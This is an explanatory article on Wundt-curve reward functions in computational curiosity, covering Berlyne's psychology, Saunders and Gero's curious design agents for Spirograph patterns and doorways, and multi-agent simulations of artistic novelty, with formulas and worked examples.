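# Wundt-curve reward functions in artificial curiosity: agents that seek intermediate novelty

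## What the Wundt curve is and how it became a reward

A Wundt-curve reward function is a formula that gives an artificial agent the most reward for moderately novel inputs, and little reward or even a penalty for inputs that are very familiar or very strange. The reward forms an inverted U when plotted against novelty. Psychologists call this shape the Wundt curve, after the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, who proposed it in the 1870s to describe the pleasantness of sensations. Since 2001 researchers have used it in design programs, computer-game characters and robots so that these agents can direct their own attention without being told what is worth looking at.

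*A Curious Design Agent* (2001), by Rob Saunders and John Gero, describes a kind of program that searches the patterns of a simulated Spirograph, a toy that draws looped figures with one toothed wheel rolling inside another, and records the patterns it finds. Suppose such a program finds three new patterns. One is almost a copy of a recorded pattern, another has familiar loops but more petals than usual, and the third is unlike anything in the record. The program gives each a numerical interest value. The near-copy gets a low value, the many-petaled pattern a high one, and the unfamiliar pattern a low one, perhaps below zero, so the search continues from the many-petaled pattern. In his thesis, *Curious Design Agents and Artificial Creativity*, Saunders argued for such programs because a creative product has to be new as well as useful, and design computing had put much of its effort into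 programs that recognize usefulness.

The agent passes over the near-copy because it offers little that is new. The strange pattern has a low value because it lies on the aversive arm, the part of the curve where reward falls as novelty rises. If the arm ends near zero, the agent is indifferent to the pattern, and if it ends below zero, the agent is averse to it. In both cases the low value could reflect wariness of the unknown, or it could only keep the agent away from material it can't make sense of. Does the aversive arm make an agent cautious, in the sense that its behavior lowers the chance of harm before it has experienced any, or does it only steer the agent between boredom and confusion?

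### From strong sensations to novel ones

Wundt's original curve related the pleasantness of a sensation to its intensity, not to novelty. He proposed it in *Grundzüge der physiologischen Psychologie* (Principles of Physiological Psychology), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt* dates to 1873–4. A stimulus below the threshold of sensation produces no feeling. Above the threshold, pleasantness grows with intensity up to a peak, then falls through a point of indifference and turns into growing unpleasantness. Salt in soup roughly follows this pattern. Other tastes fit less well. Bitterness is mostly unpleasant from the start and gets worse, while the pleasantness of sweetness rises to a maximum and then hardly drops. Wundt thought that the opposition of pleasure and displeasure suited the lower senses better than sight and hearing, where a color or tone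 of moderate strength seems grave or cheerful more than pleasant or unpleasant.

Daniel Berlyne, a British and Canadian psychologist, kept the shape of Wundt's curve but changed the axis to explain exploration. In *Curiosidad y exploracion*, Berlyne (1970) wrote that higher animals give much of their time and energy to curiosity and play, in which the senses are busy with biologically neutral things. Hunger and fear do not obviously account for this behavior. According to *Computational Curiosity* (Wu, 2015), psychologists had mostly studied which response a person makes to one standard stimulus at a time, whereas Berlyne asked which of several conspicuous stimuli a person will respond to when they appear together.

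In *Conflict, Arousal, and Curiosity* (1960) and later work, Berlyne proposed that stimuli differ in arousal potential, their capacity to excite whoever meets them. Intensity adds to it, as it did for Wundt. So do a stimulus's links with food, danger and other matters of survival, which Berlyne called its ecological properties. He called a third group the collative variables, because finding their values requires collating, or comparing, a stimulus with earlier ones or its parts with one another. The main ones are novelty, uncertainty, conflict and complexity.

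According to Berlyne, a stimulus is more novel the less often an organism has encountered it, the longer ago the last encounter was, and the less it resembles earlier stimuli. These measures can conflict. A face that someone saw once, twenty years ago, is novel by the first two, but it may closely resemble a face they see every day. The designer of an artificial agent therefore has to decide what "novelty" will mean. In Wu's survey, some agents compare a new input only with stored ones, while others also count how recently or how often the input has appeared. Berlyne thought that change, surprise (when a later stimulus contradicts an expectation) and incongruity accompany novelty but may have effects of their own.

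Uncertainty arises when an organism has difficulty selecting a response. Berlyne measured it with Shannon's entropy from information theory. One lists the possible outcomes, sorts them into classes, gives each class *i* a probability *pᵢ*, and computes

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Uncertainty is 2 bits when four classes are equally likely and 0 when one class is certain. Conflict occurs when a stimulus arouses incompatible responses, such as moving forward and moving back. It grows with the number and strength of the competing responses, how evenly matched they are, and how incompatible they are. Complexity rises with the number of distinguishable elements in a stimulus and the differences among them, and falls when the elements form a unit.

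Why should pleasure rise and then fall along this axis? By 1971, in *Aesthetics and Psychobiology*, Berlyne had an explanation in terms of two systems in the brain. A reward system produces pleasant feeling as arousal potential grows. An aversion system produces unpleasant feeling, also in growing amounts, but it needs a stronger stimulus before it starts. What the person feels is the sum:

hedonic value = reward − aversion

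Below both thresholds, neither system is active. Between them, only the reward system is active, and the curve rises. Once the aversion system starts and grows faster than the reward system, the curve falls, and it drops below zero where aversion outweighs reward. Two rising curves with different starting points can therefore produce the Wundt curve, without a single process that reverses direction. *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (Sun, Qian and Miao, 2022) explains the curve with a similar pair, a reward system and an anxiety-aversion system, taken from a later model of exploration by the psychologists Spielberger and Starr.

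Summaries of Berlyne differ over what happens at the high end of the curve. In Wu's version, too much stimulation leads to aversion or withdrawal. Sun and colleagues write that an intense stimulus sets off specific exploration, a close investigation of that stimulus, which reduces curiosity and the discomfort that comes with it, while too weak a stimulus sends people looking for anything more exciting. One animal could therefore back away from a strange object and another walk up to inspect it, even though both are at the same point on the curve. The curve plots feeling, so predicting behavior from it requires a further assumption. The inverted U also doesn't always appear in experiments with people. For musical excerpts, *Berlyne Revisited* reports an inverted U for beauty, but a steady rise with complexity for liking.

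### From a curve to a reward

The idea reached computing largely through reinforcement learning. A program, called the agent, tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action for each situation, to collect more reward in the long run. The reward normally comes from a task, such as scoring points in a game or getting a robot to its charging station. In many settings such feedback is rare or expensive to supply, which leaves the agent very little to learn from. One remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience, separately from any task reward, and can therefore receive at every step.

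Wu breaks the computation of curiosity into two steps, and the scheme fits agents that otherwise have little in common:

1. Measure the stimulation that an input causes, using one or more collative variables. For the Spirograph program this is the distance between a new pattern and the patterns it has stored.
2. Map that measurement to an interest value. The formula that does this is the agent's hedonic function.

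If *n* is the measured novelty and *h* the hedonic function, then interest is *h*(*n*). A design program can use this value to rank candidates and take the best, while Kathryn Merrick and Mary Lou Maher's game characters use it as the intrinsic reward in reinforcement learning. The difference matters for the aversive arm, because a learning agent passes rewards back to the actions that led to them. With enough experience, an agent penalized for strange inputs can learn to turn away before it reaches one.

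Whether the arm ends at zero or below also matters, though less often than one might expect. Suppose the near-copy has an interest of 0 and the many-petaled pattern 0.8. The agent picks the many-petaled pattern whether the strange pattern has an interest of 0 or −0.6. If the many-petaled pattern is removed, an agent that gives the strange pattern 0 is indifferent between it and the near-copy and may well choose the strange one, whereas an agent that gives it −0.6 stays with the near-copy.

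Some agents have no aversive arm. Macedo and Cardoso built an agent that explores and maps unknown places. It describes each object it finds as a graph, turns the graph into a numerical code, and counts the positions in which that code differs from the code of each object it has met before. The smallest count is the object's novelty. Interest equals novelty, or *h*(*n*) = *n*, so there is no real second step, and the agent is more likely to visit more novel objects. Ogino and colleagues did much the same with a robot that learned words from a caregiver. The robot scored how unusual each object was by multiplying how rarely it had seen the object's features by how little it knew about them, and turned to the object with the highest score. In Wu's terms, these agents follow the rule Avoidance of Boredom, and agents with a full Wundt curve also follow Avoidance of Anxiety.

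A designer can make interest fall at high novelty in two ways. Saunders and Gero built the fall into the hedonic function, which subtracts a rising punishment curve from a rising reward curve, much as in Berlyne's theory. The fall can also come from what the agent measures in step 1. Storck and colleagues rewarded an agent for information gain, the amount by which an observation changes its beliefs. Observing a well-known part of the environment changes them very little. Once the agent has learned the odds, the same is true of a purely random part, even though each event there remains unpredictable. The agent therefore loses interest at both low and high novelty, although the formula has no punishment term.

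### Two readings of the aversive arm

The aversive arm can be read as caution toward the unknown that the designer has built into the reward. According to Wu, William James thought curiosity was closely related to fear, with curiosity moving an organism to explore its surroundings and fear turning it away from the risks of unfamiliar things. Berlyne's aversion system fits this reading, as does the word "anxiety" in the name of Wu's second rule. If an agent cannot yet tell which unfamiliar things are dangerous, it may be reasonable for it to treat unfamiliarity as a warning.

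On this reading, strangeness should repel the agent whatever its source. A screen of random static and an orderly drawing in an unknown style should put it off equally if they are equally far from anything it has stored. The reluctance should persist even when the agent has nothing better to do, so it matters somewhat whether the arm ends below zero. Where strange things tend to be the dangerous ones, an agent with the arm should have fewer accidents than an agent without it, from the start and without first getting hurt. This behavior is comparable to neophobia, the wariness that many animals show toward new foods and objects.

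The alternative explanation is that interest falls at high novelty because the agent cannot yet learn anything from what it meets there, not because of danger. Sun and colleagues rely on the psychologist George Loewenstein, who argued that curiosity depends on a manageable gap in knowledge. A very small gap leaves the learner apathetic, and an extremely large one discourages learning. A beginner who gives up on an advanced textbook, for example, does so because they cannot follow it, not because they are afraid of it. Storck's agent fits this explanation especially well, since its reward only measures what it has learned. Yet the field's vocabulary does not separate the two explanations, and Wu classifies the agent under Avoidance of Anxiety and calls the unlearnable parts of its world "anxiety-inducing".

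If this arm of the curve reflects learning, its position should shift as the agent learns. A pattern that was once too strange should become interesting after the agent has learned a few patterns that lie between it and the familiar ones, even without evidence that it is safe. The agent should grow more interested in the drawing as it learns the style, but never in the static. On this reading, the arm would protect the agent from hazards only by accident. A dangerous object that differs a little from familiar ones, and that the agent could learn about quickly, should attract it strongly.

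The concept of "coping potential", from research on human interest, could fit either reading. *Design for Interest*, by Yoon, Desmet and van der Helm, starts from the theory that a product interests people when they find it new or complex and also judge that they have the coping potential to deal with it, meaning enough skill, knowledge and resources. A person may lack coping potential when faced with a snarling dog or a page of tensor calculus. Interest should be low in both cases, but only the dog gives the person a reason to back away.

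## Saunders and Gero's curious design agents

In his 2002 thesis, Saunders used the term "curious design agent" for an agent that chooses its design actions with the aim of producing something new. He built several programs on this idea, including the Spirograph program. *Curious Design Agents and Artificial Creativity* describes others that worked on rectilinear drawings, pictures similar to the "genetic artworks" of the computer artist Karl Sims, and doorways for large crowds. Another explored an abstract space that was useful mainly for making an agent's behavior visible. Some programs manipulated a design directly, some adjusted the settings of a parametric design, and some operated a separate tool that generated the designs. Gero's *Publications* lists four conference papers with Saunders for 2001, and the Spirograph and doorway agents appeared in two of them.

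### How the agent gets from one design to the next

The agent starts by changing a design it already has. In the Spirograph case, it alters a setting such as the size of the rolling wheel, and the simulated toy draws the resulting pattern. The agent then senses the pattern by turning the picture into a list of numbers, with 0 for a white pixel and 1 for a black one. A picture 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high, for example, becomes a list of 1,024 numbers.

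Next the agent compares the pattern with its memory, a self-organizing map. This is a type of neural network that the Finnish computer scientist Teuvo Kohonen developed. The map is a grid of cells, and each cell holds a prototype, a list of numbers as long as the input. The agent looks for the prototype *w* that lies closest to the new pattern *x* and takes the distance between them as the pattern's novelty:

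n = ‖x − w‖ = √ Σ (xⱼ − wⱼ)²

When both pictures are purely black and white, this distance is the square root of the number of pixels that differ. A pattern that differs from its closest prototype in 9 pixels has a novelty of 3. With 121 differing pixels the novelty is 11, and with 361 it is 19.

The agent converts each novelty value into an interest value and continues from the most interesting design it has found. The Creativity Post's *Artificial Creative Systems* contrasts this with earlier models of creative processes, which tried to maximize a utility function. The curious agent also picks the highest value available, but its values depend on what it has already seen, and no design can remain the most interesting for long.

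This happens because the agent also updates its map. The closest prototype moves part of the way toward the new pattern, and the prototypes in neighboring cells move by smaller amounts:

new w = w + α g (x − w)

Here *α* is the learning rate, between 0 and 1, and *g* is 1 for the closest prototype and smaller for cells farther away on the grid. Because neighbors move together, similar patterns come to occupy adjacent cells. The agent has to measure novelty before updating, because the update makes the pattern more familiar. If *α* is 0.3, a pattern with a novelty of 11 will have a novelty of 7.7 the next time the agent meets it, then 5.4, then 3.8, as the agent gets used to it.

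The map summarizes the agent's experience without recording all of it. Wu describes it as a "conceptual design space" containing the forms the agent has seen often enough to learn. A form seen only once may shift a prototype slightly, and later patterns can shift it away again. Of Berlyne's three measures of novelty, the agent therefore uses only similarity directly. Frequency and recency matter only through the prototypes, because frequent patterns shift them more often and there has been less time for other patterns to undo the effect of recent ones.

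Wu defines novelty in this model as the complement of typicality, so a highly typical pattern has little novelty. In *Novelty-Seeking Multi-Agent Systems*, Linkola, Takala and Toivonen describe it as the pixel-by-pixel deviation from the best-matching picture in the map. Both values grow as a pattern gets farther from its closest prototype, but they may use different scales, and whoever sets the hedonic function has to know the scale. An interest peak at 11 makes sense when the largest possible distance is 32, but novelty that runs from 0 to 1 would never reach it.

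Pixel distance is also a fairly crude measure of how new something looks. If a pattern of thin lines turns by a few degrees, most of the lines fall on different pixels. A person sees the same figure slightly tilted, but the agent may register high novelty. A pattern on the aversive arm of the curve may therefore be a familiar one that has been rotated slightly. Linkola and colleagues, who used pixel distance in their own Spirograph program, acknowledge that it does not fully correspond to perceived difference.

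### Reward minus punishment

The hedonic function is the difference between two S-shaped curves, or sigmoids. Wu takes it from Saunders's thesis. With slightly simpler symbols, it is

H(n) = R(n) − P(n)

R(n) = Rmax / (1 + exp(−r(n − n1)))

P(n) = Pmax / (1 + exp(−p(n − n2)))

The reward for novelty, *R*, is close to zero for familiar patterns and rises with novelty until it levels off at *Rmax*. It reaches half of *Rmax* at novelty *n1*, and *r* sets how steeply it rises there. *Pmax*, *n2* and *p* play the same roles for the punishment, *P*. The designer makes *n2* larger than *n1* so that the reward starts rising before the punishment does as novelty increases, as in Berlyne's theory.

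Wu calls *n1* and *n2* the minimum novelty that the agent rewards or punishes, but they are the midpoints of the two sigmoids. At *n* = *n1* the exponential equals 1, so the reward is half its maximum. Below *n1* the reward shrinks but never reaches zero. "Minimum" fits only when the slope is very steep, because the sigmoid then looks like a step. With a gentler slope, someone who took *n2* for the point where punishment begins would expect interest to be near its peak there, when it may have fallen by half.

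As an illustration, let *n1* be 6, *n2* be 16, both slopes be 0.8, and *Rmax* be 1. The table gives the agent's interest at each novelty value for two values of *Pmax*, along with the number of differing pixels that would produce that novelty in a black-and-white picture.

| Novelty | Differing pixels | Interest if Pmax = 1 | Interest if Pmax = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
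| 11 | 121 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 256 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 19 | 361 | 0.08 | −0.38 |
| 25 | 625 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

When *Pmax* is 1, the curve is symmetrical around a novelty of 11, halfway between the two midpoints. This is the agent's preferred novelty, *N*. A near-copy with a novelty of 3 and a strange pattern with a novelty of 19 are equally uninteresting, and interest tends to zero at still higher novelty.

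Raising *Pmax* to 1.5 hardly changes the left half of the curve and moves the peak only from 11 to about 10.7. But on the right, interest drops below zero at a novelty of about 16.9 and tends to −0.5, so the agent is now averse to strange patterns. At high novelty both sigmoids level off, so interest approaches *Rmax* − *Pmax* whatever the other parameters are. If a designer instead set *Pmax* to 0.5, interest on the right would never fall below about 0.5, and the agent would prefer moderate novelty but still choose a completely strange pattern over a near-copy.

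The slopes have less influence on the sign. If punishment rises more steeply than reward, the curve can dip slightly below zero even when the two maxima are equal. With *r* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.8, for example, interest at a novelty of 25 is about −0.02. The slopes have more effect on how selective the agent is. If both are 0.2, the agent would have only a mild preference for moderate novelty, because interest peaks at only 0.46 and is still 0.19 for a pattern that matches its prototype exactly.

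The formula that Wu credits to the thesis allows for either indifference or aversion at the high end of a Saunders agent's curve, because it gives the two maxima, *Rmax* and *Pmax*, separate symbols and fixes neither. A designer who sets *Pmax* equal to *Rmax* keeps the hump of Wundt's original curve but removes the displeasure at its high end. This difference is easy to miss because both versions look like an inverted U and people call both of them Wundt curves.

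### Why interest should peak in the middle

Saunders and Gero's own rationale for the hump was that the agent has a good chance of improving its representation of moderately novel designs. They use "representation" to mean the agent's internal model of the design, which here is the set of prototypes in the map.

The update rule helps explain the idea. A near-copy already has a good prototype, so there is little to improve. A very strange pattern has no suitable prototype, so the closest one has to move a long way to represent it, and then represents its earlier patterns less well. Suppose again that *α* is 0.3. A pattern at a distance of 19 moves its closest prototype 5.7 units. Another pattern that used to match that prototype exactly now has a novelty of up to 5.7, so the agent has partly forgotten it. A pattern at a distance of 11 moves the prototype only 3.3 units, so the agent forgets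 less.

This argument is about learning rather than danger. The Creativity Post gives a similar account of curious agents, in which a perceived lack of knowledge triggers curiosity, and exploration then reduces the uncertainty. For the same reason, a designer could let *H* go below zero to keep the agent firmly away from patterns that would waste its effort or disrupt its map.

The rationale is weak because the hedonic function doesn't measure improvement. Its only input is the distance to the closest prototype, and the rationale assumes that the agent will learn most when this distance is near *N*. That assumption can fail even in the simple example above, where a single update reduces the error on the strange pattern by 5.7 and the error on the moderately novel one by only 3.3. If only immediate improvement on the pattern itself counted, the agent should choose the strange pattern. To defend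 the peak, one has to include the harm from forgetting, or argue that a lone strange pattern is unlikely to teach the agent anything it can use elsewhere. Both points are plausible, but neither is in the formula, and the designer has to decide in advance which level of novelty is most useful.

The map makes the aversive arm behave differently from a fixed fear of the unknown, because familiarity alone can remove the aversion, as the learning explanation predicts. The agent with *Pmax* = 1.5 has an interest of −0.38 in a pattern with a novelty of 19. If it sees this pattern once and updates its map with a learning rate of *α* = 0.3, the novelty falls to 13.3 and the interest rises to 0.84. With *α* = 0.05, three exposures are enough to bring the interest above zero.

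Learning is not quite the right description either, as one can see by giving the same agent random static. Suppose that every pixel is black or white with equal probability. A new frame of static differs from a typical black-and-white prototype in about half of its 1,024 pixels, which gives it a novelty of about 22.6. Interest is close to zero with *Pmax* = 1 and about −0.49 with *Pmax* = 1.5. So far the curve does what its defenders would want. Now let the agent see many frames, each different, with a small learning rate. The closest prototype drifts toward the average of all these frames, which is a uniform gray. Every pixel of a new frame then differs from the prototype by one half, and the distance is

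√(1,024 × 0.25) = 16

At a novelty of 16, interest is 0.50 with *Pmax* = 1 and 0.25 with *Pmax* = 1.5. The agent has developed a lasting, moderate interest in static, from which it can learn nothing more. These numbers depend on the parameters, and a lower *n2* would keep the static uninteresting. But the agent still could not tell from its distance to a prototype whether it can learn to reduce that distance further. Storck's agent, which counts changes in its beliefs, would stop receiving a reward here.

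A rough match between novelty and usefulness may be enough for some purposes. *A Self Training System That Learns Through Experimentation* describes a curious agent that searches combinations of user-supplied shapes. What it finds becomes the training set for a neural network, so the user does not have to prepare one. An occasional useless example does little harm here, because the designer needs a steady supply of new material that still has some connection with the old.

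### The Spirograph agent

Spirograph patterns make a good test for this sort of search because a very small space of settings contains a large variety of pictures. Let *A* be the radius of the fixed ring, *b* the radius of the wheel that rolls inside it, and *d* the distance of the pen from the wheel's center. When the center of the wheel has traveled through an angle *θ* around the ring, the pen is at

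x = (A − b) cos θ + d cos((A − b)θ / b)

y = (A − b) sin θ − d sin((A − b)θ / b)

The pen returns to its starting point once both motions have completed a whole number of turns. With a ring of radius 200 and a wheel of radius 80, this takes two trips around the ring and draws a clear figure with five petals. If the wheel's radius is increased by about one percent, to 81, the pen needs 81 trips and draws 200 petals, so close together that the figure looks like a gray ring.

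The curious agent judged novelty by the picture rather than by how far it had moved through the settings, because in some places a noticeable change to the wheel produces a picture much like the last one, while in others a tiny change produces a very different one. According to Linkola and colleagues, the agent measured how far each new image deviated from the best match in its self-organizing map. The more novelty it found, the smaller the changes it made to the settings, so it moved quickly through monotonous regions and concentrated on those where the pictures varied more.

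One would hope for this outcome from a curious designer, and it required no human judgment about which patterns were attractive. But it is better evidence for the rising side of the Wundt curve than for the falling side. As Linkola and colleagues describe it, the step rule has no upper limit, so the strangest pictures would slow the agent down the most. They mention a peaked hedonic function only for Saunders and Gero's multi-agent experiments. Wu, by contrast, includes the Wundt curve in the description of the 2001 model. Both accounts could be right if interest determined which pattern the agent continued from and novelty determined the size of its next step. Even then, the step rule alone could explain the concentration on variable regions.

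Linkola and colleagues later removed the falling side of the hedonic function, so their agents were not punished for high novelty. These agents also explored Spirograph patterns, but with two adjustable settings, because they could vary the pen's position, which the 2001 agent had kept fixed. The researchers replaced the self-organizing map with a plain list of remembered pictures, partly because a map is sensitive to its parameters. Each agent drew several new patterns near its current settings and moved to the one farthest from anything in its memory. It kept that pattern only if its novelty reached a threshold, 3.2 in the standard setup.

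The agents worked well without protection from patterns that were too strange. In the standard setup, each of 16 agents considered 16 new patterns per round. An agent could veto patterns it found too familiar, and those that survived went to a vote. Linkola and colleagues ran the system until it had accepted 200 patterns. The average novelty of the accepted patterns rose with the number of agents. The number of rounds needed fell until there were about four agents and then rose again, because larger groups collectively rejected more patterns.

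One reason is that the agents could not get far from the familiar. They looked only at patterns close to their current settings, and although a small change in the settings can produce a big change in the picture, the result is still a Spirograph pattern. The worst that could happen was an empty page, since some settings place the whole figure outside the picture. A blank image might be novel the first time, but the agent then remembers it and is unlikely to choose another. An aversive arm could reduce wasted search, but it couldn't make the agent usefully cautious, because nothing in this space can harm the agent or anyone else.

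Linkola and colleagues weren't trying to test the Wundt curve, and their agents differ from the 2001 agent in number, memory and search method, so their results don't show that punishing high novelty is useless. A direct test would run two agents in the same space, identical except that one has *Pmax* set to zero, and compare the patterns they find and the number of steps they need.

### The doorway agent

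*Designing for Interest and Novelty* (2001), also by Saunders and Gero, applies the same idea to a field where strangeness can have practical consequences. It describes a design agent that explores how the emergent behavior of crowds affects the performance of doorways. Emergent behavior arises from the interactions of many individuals without any of them intending it. Saunders and Gero cite a model of pedestrians by the physicists Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár, in which each walker feels a pull toward a destination and a push away from walls and other people. Walkers heading in the same direction then tend to form lanes, and two crowds that meet at a narrow opening tend to take turns passing through it.

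A designer cannot predict these effects from a drawing of the door. Two doorways may look almost alike but handle a crowd quite differently, because opposing streams of people settle into lanes at one and keep blocking each other at the other. The thesis therefore lists doorways among its non-visual domains. Novelty here depends on what the crowd does, so an ordinary-looking door can be novel if people move through it in an unfamiliar way.

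The agent might widen a door step by step, with the flow of people improving a little each time. These results soon become familiar, and the agent's interest declines. At a certain width, the two streams separate into lanes and the flow suddenly improves. The crowd's behavior is new but still has much in common with earlier cases, so the agent's interest rises and it tries more doors of about this width. Curiosity seems well suited to this sort of discovery, since nobody had to tell the agent to look for lanes.

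The aversive arm becomes a problem if the next doorway produces a complete jam, with a pattern of movement unlike anything in the map. The agent gives this result a low interest value and turns to other designs. It would also turn away from a doorway that let people through unusually fast, if the crowd's behavior there were equally unfamiliar, so someone watching only its choices might mistake its avoidance of the jam for prudence. Unless the designer adds a separate measure of usefulness, the agent has no representation of injury or congestion as bad. No one gets hurt in a simulation, so a cautious designer would probably want to spend more time on the jam to find out what caused it.

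The doorway paper cites work by Lionel Tarassenko and colleagues, who used novelty detection to find masses in mammograms, and by Keith Worden, who used it to find structural faults. In both applications, the system learns what normal cases look like and flags deviations, and the largest deviations deserve the most attention. Saunders and Gero started from the same kind of measurement but applied a Wundt curve to it, so their agent gives the largest deviations the least attention.

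## The Digital Clockwork Muse, a society of curious agents

The Spirograph and doorway agents worked alone. In *The Digital Clockwork Muse* (2001), Saunders and Gero put several curious agents together. The agents make abstract images, show the interesting ones to their peers, and give credit for one another's images when the interest value is high enough. An agent may therefore find its own strange work very interesting and still receive no credit for it from the others.

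### Martindale's Law of Novelty

The title refers to *The Clockwork Muse* (1990), a book by the psychologist Colin Martindale about why artistic styles change. Martindale imagined a society with a "Law of Novelty" that forbids repeating any word or deed and punishes offenders with ostracism. He thought artists already live under a milder version of this law, because audiences get used to what they have seen and then ignore anyone who repeats it. Saunders and Gero built their simulation to test this idea.

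Martindale had already described the mechanism in *Aesthetic Evolution* (1986). Artists must keep producing new work to counter boredom, and this pressure makes art steadily more novel, unpredictable and complex. Dreamlike content comes in waves, increasing while a style lasts and declining when a new style replaces it.

Martindale later argued that art would eventually use up its novelty and die out. Dickins (2009), in *Changes in art*, disputed both his use of evolutionary theory and his notion of novelty. The objection about novelty matters for the simulation because its agents measure novelty against what they remember, and they forget part of what they have seen. An old style can become new to them again, so they need not run out of novelty as Martindale predicted.

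Martindale's Law of Novelty includes a penalty only for repetition. Saunders and Gero's agents use the Wundt curve, which adds a penalty for work that is too novel. Their simulation therefore tests Martindale's law together with an aversion to extreme novelty that isn't part of the law.

### How the agents make, judge and share images

Each image comes from a formula that assigns a color to every point. The agents evolve these formulas by genetic programming, which changes and recombines them and keeps the ones that do well under a selection rule, in this case the agent's own interest.

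Before judging an image, an agent reduces it to its edges. Motz (2025) rebuilt the simulation for a Leiden bachelor thesis, *Modeling social creativity with large-scale multi-agent systems*, and explains that the original used a Laplacian filter to find places where brightness changes sharply. A fixed threshold then turned every pixel into either edge or background, producing a 32 by 32 grid of ones and zeros. The agent compares this grid with its self-organizing map, as the Spirograph agent did, and gets a novelty value between 0 and 32.

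Motz also sets out the algorithm in the form that Saunders later published. In every time step, each agent does the following:

1. It recalculates its interest in its current image, which may have become more familiar.
2. It evaluates the images that others have sent, adds them to its memory and returns its interest values to the senders as feedback. It submits an image to a shared archive, called the domain, if its interest exceeds a threshold. If a received image is more interesting than its own current one, it adopts that image.
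3. It makes a new image from the current one and adds it to memory. It sends the new image to a peer if its interest passes another threshold, and continues from it if it is more interesting than the current one.
4. It updates its running interest level, S, to αS + (1 − α)h, where *h* is its interest in the current image and *α* determines how much the past counts. If S is too low, the agent is bored and looks at an image from the domain, which it adopts if that is more interesting.

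Only an agent that receives a new image can submit it to the domain, so agents cannot add their own. This rule follows the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's view that creativity depends on a field of people who decide which works enter a culture's store of knowledge.

No step in this algorithm uses the feedback an agent receives. An observer can use credit to see which agents the others appreciate, but an agent that receives none keeps working, and its preferred novelty doesn't change.

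### Preferred novelty and complexity

Saunders and Gero first examined whether a stronger taste for novelty leads to more complex images. They ran groups of three agents for 50 time steps with different values of the preferred novelty, *N*, and measured the fractal dimension of the images. Fractal dimension describes how thoroughly a figure fills the space around it. To estimate it, one typically covers the figure with a grid of boxes of side *ε* and counts the boxes that contain some part of it. As the boxes shrink, the count grows roughly as

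count(ε) ∝ ε^(−D)

where *D* is the fractal dimension. A smooth line has a dimension of 1, a filled area has a dimension of 2, and a crinkled or densely branching line lies somewhere between them. In the experiment, fractal dimension rose by about 0.1 for each unit of preferred novelty. This slope cannot hold over the whole scale, because an increase of ten units would already take a figure from a line to a filled area.

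The result fits Martindale's claim that a demand for novelty makes art more complex. But the experiment compared short runs by groups with different preferences, so it doesn't show the long-term rise in complexity that Martindale predicted within an artistic tradition.

The novelty measure may also account for part of the link. For a novelty of 19, two edge maps must differ in 361 pixels, so they need at least 361 edge pixels between them. A novelty of 3 requires only nine. This bound is approximate for the prototypes in an agent's memory, which are blends of several images, but sparse drawings still have too few edges to give an agent with a high *N* the novelty it prefers, however original they look. The agent has to find that novelty in crowded images, which tend to have a higher fractal dimension. A measure that compared the shapes in the images might produce a weaker relation.

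### Ten similar agents and two outliers

The most direct test of the Law of Novelty used twelve agents. Ten had a preferred novelty of 11, one of 3 and one of 19. The agent at 3 was conservative, preferring images close to what it already knew, and the agent at 19 was radical. The ten similar agents earned an average credit of 5.57, while both outliers earned 0.

Martindale's law predicts the conservative agent's result. Its peers ignored it because they had little interest in small variations on familiar work. The radical agent's result depends on the aversive arm. The table illustrates this by comparing the interest of two agents. One has the illustrative curve used for the Spirograph agent, which also peaks at a novelty of 11, and the other has the same reward for novelty but no punishment.

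| Novelty of an image to the recipient | Interest with the aversive arm | Interest without it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 11 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 19 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

If the ten agents' Wundt curves had no aversive arm, they would still ignore near-copies, but they would probably give the radical agent at least as much credit as they gave one another. Saunders and Gero did not run this version, so their experiment shows only that a society of agents with Wundt curves ignores both kinds of outlier, which is close to what they designed each agent to do.

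The novelty-seeking society of Linkola and colleagues is closer to Martindale's law as he stated it, because its members veto images only for being too familiar. Linkola and colleagues note that a bell-shaped curve could still be justified if very strange artifacts are hard to use, and that adding a measure of value to their agents might bring back a similar curve. They didn't compare how conservative and radical members fared, and all their agents had the same aims and thresholds.

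The zero scores also come from a very small sample, with a single outlier on each side. Saunders's later chapter, *Multi-Agent Based Models of Social Creativity*, describes the Digital Clockwork Muse results as coming from "small scale investigations". More runs would help because chance strongly affects which images agents evolve and the order in which they see them, so an outlier might occasionally make something the majority likes.

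A further difficulty is that moderate novelty earned the most credit because the ten moderate agents were the majority. Each agent gives credit for novelty near its own preference, so an agent whose preference is close to that of many others has more agents likely to give it credit. If ten agents had preferred a novelty of 19, an agent that preferred 11 would probably have received no credit.

### Cliques

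Saunders and Gero's experiments with mixed groups support this interpretation. One run combined agents that preferred a novelty of 6 with agents that preferred 15, and another combined agents at 9 with agents at 12. The agents formed cliques, in which members gave credit mainly to others with the same preference, so the society as a whole did not reward any single level of novelty. An agent at 15 would have been too radical for the agents at 6, but it still received credit from others at 15.

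A clique can reinforce itself. Members adopt one another's images and add them to their memories, so they come to find the same things familiar. A new variation made by one member is then likely to be about as new to the others as to its maker, while agents outside the clique, who have different memories, may find it much stranger.

Agents at 6 and 15 should separate more sharply than agents at 9 and 12. If the illustrative curve is moved to peak at an agent's own preference, an image 9 units from the peak has an interest of about 0.04, while an image 3 units away has an interest of 0.83, compared with 0.96 at the peak. Agents at 6 and 15 would therefore have almost no reason to reward one another, while agents at 9 and 12 would like much of one another's work. A division between agents at 9 and 12 would depend more on the thresholds, a narrower curve, or differences between the agents' memories.

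The designers had also built the division into the population by giving each agent one of two preferences, with nothing in between. Motz wanted to know whether cliques would appear without a built-in division, and ran societies of 20 to 500 agents whose preferences followed a bell curve. Most agents preferred moderate novelty, and a few were conservative or radical. Motz replaced the self-organizing map with a list of remembered images and measured novelty by comparing features that the neural network ResNet-18 extracted from them.

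To detect cliques, Motz used modularity, which compares the number of links inside communities with the number one would expect by chance:

Q = Σ [L/m − (d/2m)²]

The sum runs over all communities. *L* is the number of links inside a community, *d* is the total number of link ends belonging to its members, and *m* is the number of links in the whole network. Two equally large cliques with no links between them have a modularity of 0.5, and a network without community structure has a modularity near 0. Motz required a value above 0.3 for at least 1,000 steps before calling the cliques stable.

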